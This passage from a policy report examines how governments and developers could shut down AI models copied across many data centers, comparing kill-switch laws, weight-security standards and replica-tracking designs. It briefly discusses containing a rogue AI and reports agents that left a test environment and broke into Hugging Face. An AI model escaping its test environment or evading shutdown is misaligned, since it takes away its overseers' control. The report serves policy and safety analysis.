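All three are meant to work on copies that nobody has located, so they don't need a list of copies, but they have serious problems. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer considers a complete global network shutdown particularly difficult and is unsure whether the multiplying programs could compete with a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher adds that a hunter program would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also mentions electromagnetic weapons and cutting parts of the power grid, but leaves open whether anyone could shut down a widely spread system.

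### Tracking chips is not the same as tracking copies

Neither Gruetzemacher nor *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* asks developers to keep a list of replicas. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his plan altogether. The other paper proposes tracking the hardware, and rates how ready each method is:

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
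| Regular inspections of data centers | High |
| Concentrating AI chips in a few registered data centers | Medium |
| Chips that report their own location | Low |

It also suggests tracing a rogue AI to particular machines during an emergency, for instance by its internet address, and having cloud companies verify customers' identities so that an AI can't easily rent more chips.

A register of chips would narrow the search a great deal by showing where a large model could run, but it wouldn't show whether the model was running there. A data center with 100,000 chips of 80 GB each could hold about 4,000 replicas of the example model, or none. The register would also miss stored copies, because a disk holding 2 TB of weights needs no AI chips.

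The main recommendations in RAND's report on emergency preparedness include sharing information on computing resources, but not a list of model copies. The report does note one problem that copies cause, which is that people can run and modify open models with little oversight, making early warning signs harder to detect.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, instead focuses its playbook for policymakers on three things that people outside the model can control: where and for what purpose someone uses it, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The manufacturer's agent, for example, might be able to draft emails but need a person's approval to send them.

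These limits apply to each deployment separately, so the number of copies matters less as long as every operator sets the limits properly. But if a copy is stolen, the thief sets its limits. Stix and colleagues also call for emergency plans that are wide-reaching and easy to put into effect. For a large model, these plans would have to include the companies that host it.

### Who would give the order?

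Gruetzemacher expects developers to handle many Class 0 incidents themselves, governments to take over as the measures become more damaging, and several countries to act at once in the worst cases. He acknowledges that he hasn't worked out the international part of his plan. He writes that without cooperation, a country could manage a widely spread incident only by violating other countries' sovereignty.

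RAND divides the work of handling a loss of control among developers, government departments and national AI safety institutes. It also finds that companies' safety frameworks have no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. If Germany and Singapore used different thresholds, one could shut down its copies of the model while the other kept its own running.

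The chain of command may be unclear even within one company. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined published safety frameworks and regulations to work out who controls AI agents inside a typical leading developer. They found no named person or body with authority to pause or restrict a model in internal use, although they did find one with authority to expand its use early. Companies may have someone in that role without disclosing it, but an outside official would still not know whom to call.

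### "Full shutdown" in SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. TechRound, in *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, calls the bill the most direct attempt to write AI kill switches into law.

The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. It defined this as stopping:

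1. the training of the model
2. the model itself, where the developer controls it
3. all derivatives of the model that the developer controls

The definition covered replicas because derivatives included unmodified copies. In the example, the developer would have needed a way to stop the model in Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore together. A full shutdown meant ending operation and did not require deleting files, so stored weights could have remained.

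The restriction to copies under the developer's control left out stolen copies and open-weight models that other people had downloaded. This was sensible, because a developer can't promise to switch off a stranger's computer. The status of copies on a cloud company's machines was less clear, since both the developer and the cloud company might control them. The bill partly dealt with this by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources that certain big customers used to train or run models. It didn't require anyone to record where the copies were.

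### What current laws require

California's later law, SB 53, dropped the shutdown requirement. It instead requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, including some losses of control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to have a stop button or something similar, but this applies to the individual system and not to every copy of the model behind it. The Act also lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power applies to the EU market, so a copy in Virginia serving American customers could keep running.

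The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to requiring a list of copies. Its security measures include an internal register of the devices and locations where a developer stores weights it hasn't made public. The register is meant to prevent theft, but responders would need much the same information to shut a model down. However, the code is voluntary, and the register stays with the developer and can't include copies the developer doesn't know about.

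| Law or bill | Ability to shut down all copies | Record of where they are |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
| SB 53 (California) | Not required | Not required |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No general requirement, but the Commission can ask for withdrawal | Internal register under the voluntary code |
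| AI Kill Switch Act (2026 bill) | Required, but "shut down" has no definition | Not required |

### The bills of 2026

The US government based its June order to Anthropic on export-control law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that no coherent legal framework governs when, or by what standard, the government should use such power. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill with explicit rules.

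The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system they offer to others, if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, and "shut down" the system. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) also lists slowing a system down as a requirement, but under the bill's text, the Department of Homeland Security would only have to consider requiring that.

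After a serious incident, the department could order a shutdown, and the process would go as follows:

1. The company carries out the order, preserves the weights and usage data, and notifies operators and users as far as practicable.
2. It confirms to the department that it has complied.
3. The department checks this through audits, remote data or visits to the sites.
4. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but has to keep obeying in the meantime.

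Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Preserving the weights helps investigators and makes the shutdown reversible, as it was for Fable 5.

A list of copies would help most during the checking step. An inspector who finds the machines in Virginia idle still wouldn't know whether copies were running in Singapore. The department could demand documents, but it would then be compiling the list during the emergency.

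The bill refers to the technology "of such covered entity", so it is unclear whether an order to Anthropic would oblige AWS to stop the copies it hosts on Bedrock. AWS might itself be a covered company if it earned enough from the model, and the department could then send it a separate order. Smaller hosts of an open-weight model would fall below the revenue threshold.

The bill might also not cover models used only internally, because it defines a covered company as one that offers the technology to others. It excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, but the agents had left the test environment by the time they broke in, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies.

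Other proposals from 2026 are less specific about shutdown. An article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website describes the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, as a national standard for risk management, audits and incident reports. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Blocking a release acts before customer demand spreads a model across regions and clouds, but the developer may already have copied it for backup or internal use.

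In November, California returned to model shutdowns, an idea that Newsom had vetoed. The Governor of California's office, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommended that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

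Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals leave dangerously unclear who would act, what they would shut off and when it would be justified. California's legislators could settle much of the question of what to shut off by reviving the definition in SB 1047, explicitly naming the cloud companies' copies and requiring developers to keep a current list of sites.

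## Could developers keep fewer copies?

A developer that served its model from 4 regions instead of 20 would give thieves fewer places to attack and responders fewer places to shut down. It would also lose more of its capacity whenever a region failed, and some customers with data-residency rules would have to switch to another provider. Developers of commercial models mostly accept having many copies and try to control who can make or move them.

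### The security argument for few copies

A thief needs only one copy. If each of *n* sites has probability *q* of losing the weights to a thief in a year, and the thefts are independent, then:

probability that a thief gets the model = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If *q* is 1%, the probability is about 4% with 4 sites and 18% with 20. The extra copies that protect a model from accidents therefore make it easier to steal. The formula overstates the benefit of closing sites if one stolen password would open all of them, and understates it if the developer closes its least secure sites first.

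RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), based partly on interviews with 32 experts, makes an early case for keeping few copies. It defines five security levels, from SL1, which protects against amateurs, to SL5, which protects against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At SL2, a developer keeps its copies on a limited number of monitored systems, and either blocks stray copies or regularly searches for them. At SL3, it stores the weights in "a small number of centrally managed locations". Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy, such as one for a new data center, and the developer records it.

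RAND doesn't say how many locations are too many. It considers only theft, not a model's availability, although it notes that customers' need for constant access limits how far a developer can isolate a model.

One of its suggestions shows how strong that limit is. For researchers who run their own code on the weights, RAND proposes capping all output at less than 1% of the weights' size per year. For the example model, that is 20 GB a year, or about 5 billion tokens of text:

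5 × 10⁹ tokens ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 160 tokens per second

If a chat user receives 50 tokens per second, the cap would allow about three users at a time. For public services, RAND therefore suggests using an interface that accepts only text and returns only the model's output instead. Its experts disagreed about caps even for internal use. Some considered them very effective and cheap, while others thought they would fail and seriously disrupt legitimate work.

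### What would the strictest standard allow?

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from leading AI companies, published a draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft proposes keeping all machines with direct access to the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility. A developer could have several enclaves but couldn't connect them directly by network. Any transfer too large for an enclave's outbound limit would have to be made on encrypted drives.

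The draft doesn't cap the number of enclaves, and couriers carrying drives can deliver a finished model to each one fast enough. A courier who delivers 2 TB in a day matches a connection of about 185 Mbps. Relying on couriers would slow training across sites far more, since ordinary data-parallel training of the example model exchanges 2 TB every 20 seconds. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible, and ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough.

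The SL5 standard is mainly for a company whose models do AI research internally, which could manage with a few sites. Serving the public is harder. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) listed whether developers could continue answering requests at all under SL5 as an open question. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a partial answer by describing sites with one-way data links that a developer could build today with proven technology. Limited connectivity and fixed software make these sites unsuitable for most customers, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

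US government standards are still at an early stage. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes a first public draft on AI data center security from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A NIST workshop agenda (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3.

### How one developer controls its copies

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it protects weights. Its February 2026 risk report describes a control that stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside an approved area, and a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights. The company also limits the flow of data out of the systems that hold weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, from April 2026, the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access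 to those systems and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

None of these controls requires a small number of copies. The February report lists Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best model, on three outside clouds as well as the company's own service.

Anthropic has become more optimistic about isolation. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes mainly tested how much isolation would reduce productivity, and they lacked the corresponding physical security.

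Isolation can also make a copy harder to supervise. In February, Anthropic was providing special versions of Claude for national security work on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and it did not monitor how people used them.

### More copies, or different models?

Developers tend to use many sites because customers want fast answers, local processing and reliable service, and because chips are in short supply. Regulation can be another reason. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to prepare for failures of the technology they use. For services that support critical or important functions, they need a plan for leaving a supplier without disrupting their business. They also have to consider the risk of depending too heavily on one supplier.

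DORA doesn't require a bank to have a model in any particular number of regions. A bank that fears a regional outage can use a second region, and one that fears trouble at AWS can use the same model on Azure. But more copies would not have helped a bank that depended on Fable 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic withdrew the model from every cloud and the bank needed a different one.

The political reaction to the withdrawal was mainly about control. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, warned that others can shut off infrastructure they control. Many European responses focused on Mistral, a French AI company. The German politician Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore, while Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, favored smaller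 models that need less computing power.

Fable 5 already ran in Sweden when Anthropic withdrew it, so another copy in Europe under the same control would have made no difference. European data centers would help only if Europeans also controlled a model to run in them. That could be a new European model or an open-weight one. Running an open-weight model would add copies that its developer couldn't withdraw.

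| What the customer fears | What would help |
|---|---|
| An outage in one region | The same model in another region |
| Trouble at one cloud company | The same model on another cloud |
| A law that requires local processing | The same model inside the area |
| The developer withdrawing the model | A different model |
| A foreign government cutting off access | A model under local control, such as an open-weight one |

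Nine days before the withdrawal, the European Commission had proposed a law aimed at tripling the EU's data center capacity over five to seven years. The new capacity could hold European models, more copies of American ones, or both.

### From 20 regions to 4

Suppose the developer serves its model from 20 equally large regions, spread evenly among its customers, and then keeps only Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Singapore.

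Each remaining region has to cover five times the area. Distances grow with the square root of the area, so the average distance to the nearest region rises by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. An average of 1,500 kilometers, for example, would become about 3,350. Light in a fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the average round trip would rise from 15 to 34 milliseconds. Real cables take detours, so both times would be longer.

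Keeping fewer copies would affect some uses more than others. If a user in São Paulo lost a nearby region and had to rely on Virginia, about 7,600 kilometers away, each round trip would take at least 76 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters for a written answer that takes 10 seconds to generate, but an agent that calls the model 300 times in a row would lose about 23 seconds. Voice conversations would suffer most, because people notice short pauses.

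An outage in one region would remove 25% of the capacity instead of 5%. If every region is equally likely to fail, outages would be a fifth as frequent, so the average loss over many years would be the same.

To keep serving everyone after losing one region, the other *n* − 1 regions must be able to do all the work. If the work keeps *W* chips busy, the developer needs:

total chips = W × n / (n − 1)

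For every 1,000 busy chips, that comes to 1,053 chips in total with 20 regions and 1,333 with 4, an increase of 27%. Each of the four regions would also need 333 chips instead of 53, which may be hard to arrange when chips are scarce.

| | 20 regions | 4 regions |
|---|---|---|
| Average round trip | 15 milliseconds | 34 milliseconds |
| Capacity lost in one outage | 5% | 25% |
| Chips needed per 1,000 busy ones | 1,053 | 1,333 |
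| Regions responders must reach | 20 | 4 |
| Chance of cutting off all of them, at 95% each | 36% | 81% |
| Chance of theft in a year, at 1% per region | 18% | 4% |

The last three rows assume the developer deletes the stored weights from the 16 regions it leaves. If it only stops serving the model from them, responders still have 20 regions to reach. A model stored in four regions on each of three clouds would be in up to 12 places, and a backup elsewhere would add another.

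The developer would also lose customers whose data must stay in a country without one of the four regions, such as India. An attacker could do more damage to the service with one strike. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) says that sites for training leading models hold an "unprecedented concentration of value".

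For a commercial model, losing distant customers is a large sacrifice for a benefit that matters mainly when central withdrawal fails. The case for keeping copies at only four sites is much stronger for a model used only by the developer's staff, since it has no such customers.

### Keeping many copies under control

Developers can also keep most of their regions and make the copies easier to find or stop. Parts of five such designs are already in use:

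| Design | In documented use | Proposed or planned |
|---|---|---|
| A record of every replica | Anthropic's published list of models by platform | A complete, current list of sites for responders |
| Keys limited to certain regions | Ordinary cloud keys that work in one region | Keys that only approved chips can obtain |
| Few sites at first | Several launches on Bedrock | A rule that ties expansion to safety |
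| Failover that responders can switch off | AWS's switch for one service in October 2025 | A switch for one model across all regions |
| A weaker model as a substitute | Opus 4.8 for some Fable 5 requests | A tested emergency plan for all customers |

Keeping a record probably takes the least work of these options. If several people already have to approve each stored copy, the developer can create the entries from their approvals. Replicas on chips are harder to track because operators constantly start and stop them, so the software that starts them would have to update the record automatically.

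Existing inventories are less detailed. RAND recommends a central inventory of the models a company has in production, but a single entry for Fable 5 could satisfy that without naming the sites that hold copies. Anthropic aims to have central records of its critical AI development work by January 2027, but it hasn't specified whether these will list every replica. It has also built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, which could help find deployments running different weights from those on record.

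A developer's list of its copies would not include stolen ones, and a thief could use the list to find copies to steal. The developer would need to protect the list and store it in more than one region, so that responders don't lose it as South Korean officials lost their inventory in Daejeon.

Limiting decryption keys to certain regions would control where someone can run the weights, even if the encrypted files are everywhere. In a stronger version of this design, a chip proves its identity with a secret built in at the factory, and a key service releases the key only if that chip is on an approved list. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on one attempt, the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, so it doesn't yet show that the system works in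 a data center.

Someone could move an approved chip to a place that isn't approved. The protection also depends on the chip keeping the decrypted weights secret, and Thiergart and colleagues point out that the security guarantees of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks. Relying on the key service also makes the system less reliable, because machines that restart while the service is down can't load the model.

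Models already commonly start at a few sites, as GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 did on Bedrock. Scarce chips and fear of misuse are more likely reasons for this than ease of shutdown, but a model is still easier to shut down while it runs at only a few sites. Even a few weeks of this could help, because serious problems can appear quickly. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after releasing it, and OpenAI began undoing its faulty GPT-4o update three days after release.

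Keeping fewer copies slows service for distant users and delays sales to customers who need local processing. Limiting copies at one cloud company also achieves little if another company already serves the model from several regions, as Microsoft did with GPT-5.5.

If failover had an off switch, the developer could keep it on to protect against ordinary accidents and turn it off during an emergency. AWS engineers suspended failover for their load-balancing service in October 2025, though they did so to restore service, not to contain a model. A switch for one model would have to stop new deployments and the redirection of requests in every region. The developer can't pause the many job queues that belong to customers. It could refuse their requests for the model, which would stop the work just as well, but that amounts to withdrawing the model.

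While the switch is off, a real fire in Frankfurt would interrupt service for customers there. An intruder who controlled the switch could also deliberately interrupt their service, so the developer would have to guard the switch as carefully as the weights.

The last design, an emergency substitute, makes withdrawing a model less disruptive for customers, so a developer or government could be quicker to order a withdrawal. Opus 4.8 automatically answered the requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked, but during the June withdrawal customers had to switch to Opus 4.8 themselves.

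Switching everyone automatically would require keeping the substitute's weights at or near every serving site. The chips that had been running the withdrawn model could then load them, probably within minutes. Customers would have to test the substitute in advance, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another, and a weaker model may be unable to do some of the work.

The substitute also must not share the fault that caused the withdrawal. Opus 4.8 would have been a poor choice if the aim in June had been to stop people from finding the vulnerabilities that worried the government, because Anthropic's tests showed that it could find them too. A model from another developer is less likely to share a fault that arose in training, but it takes more work to prepare, and the original developer can't switch customers to it without the other developer's agreement.
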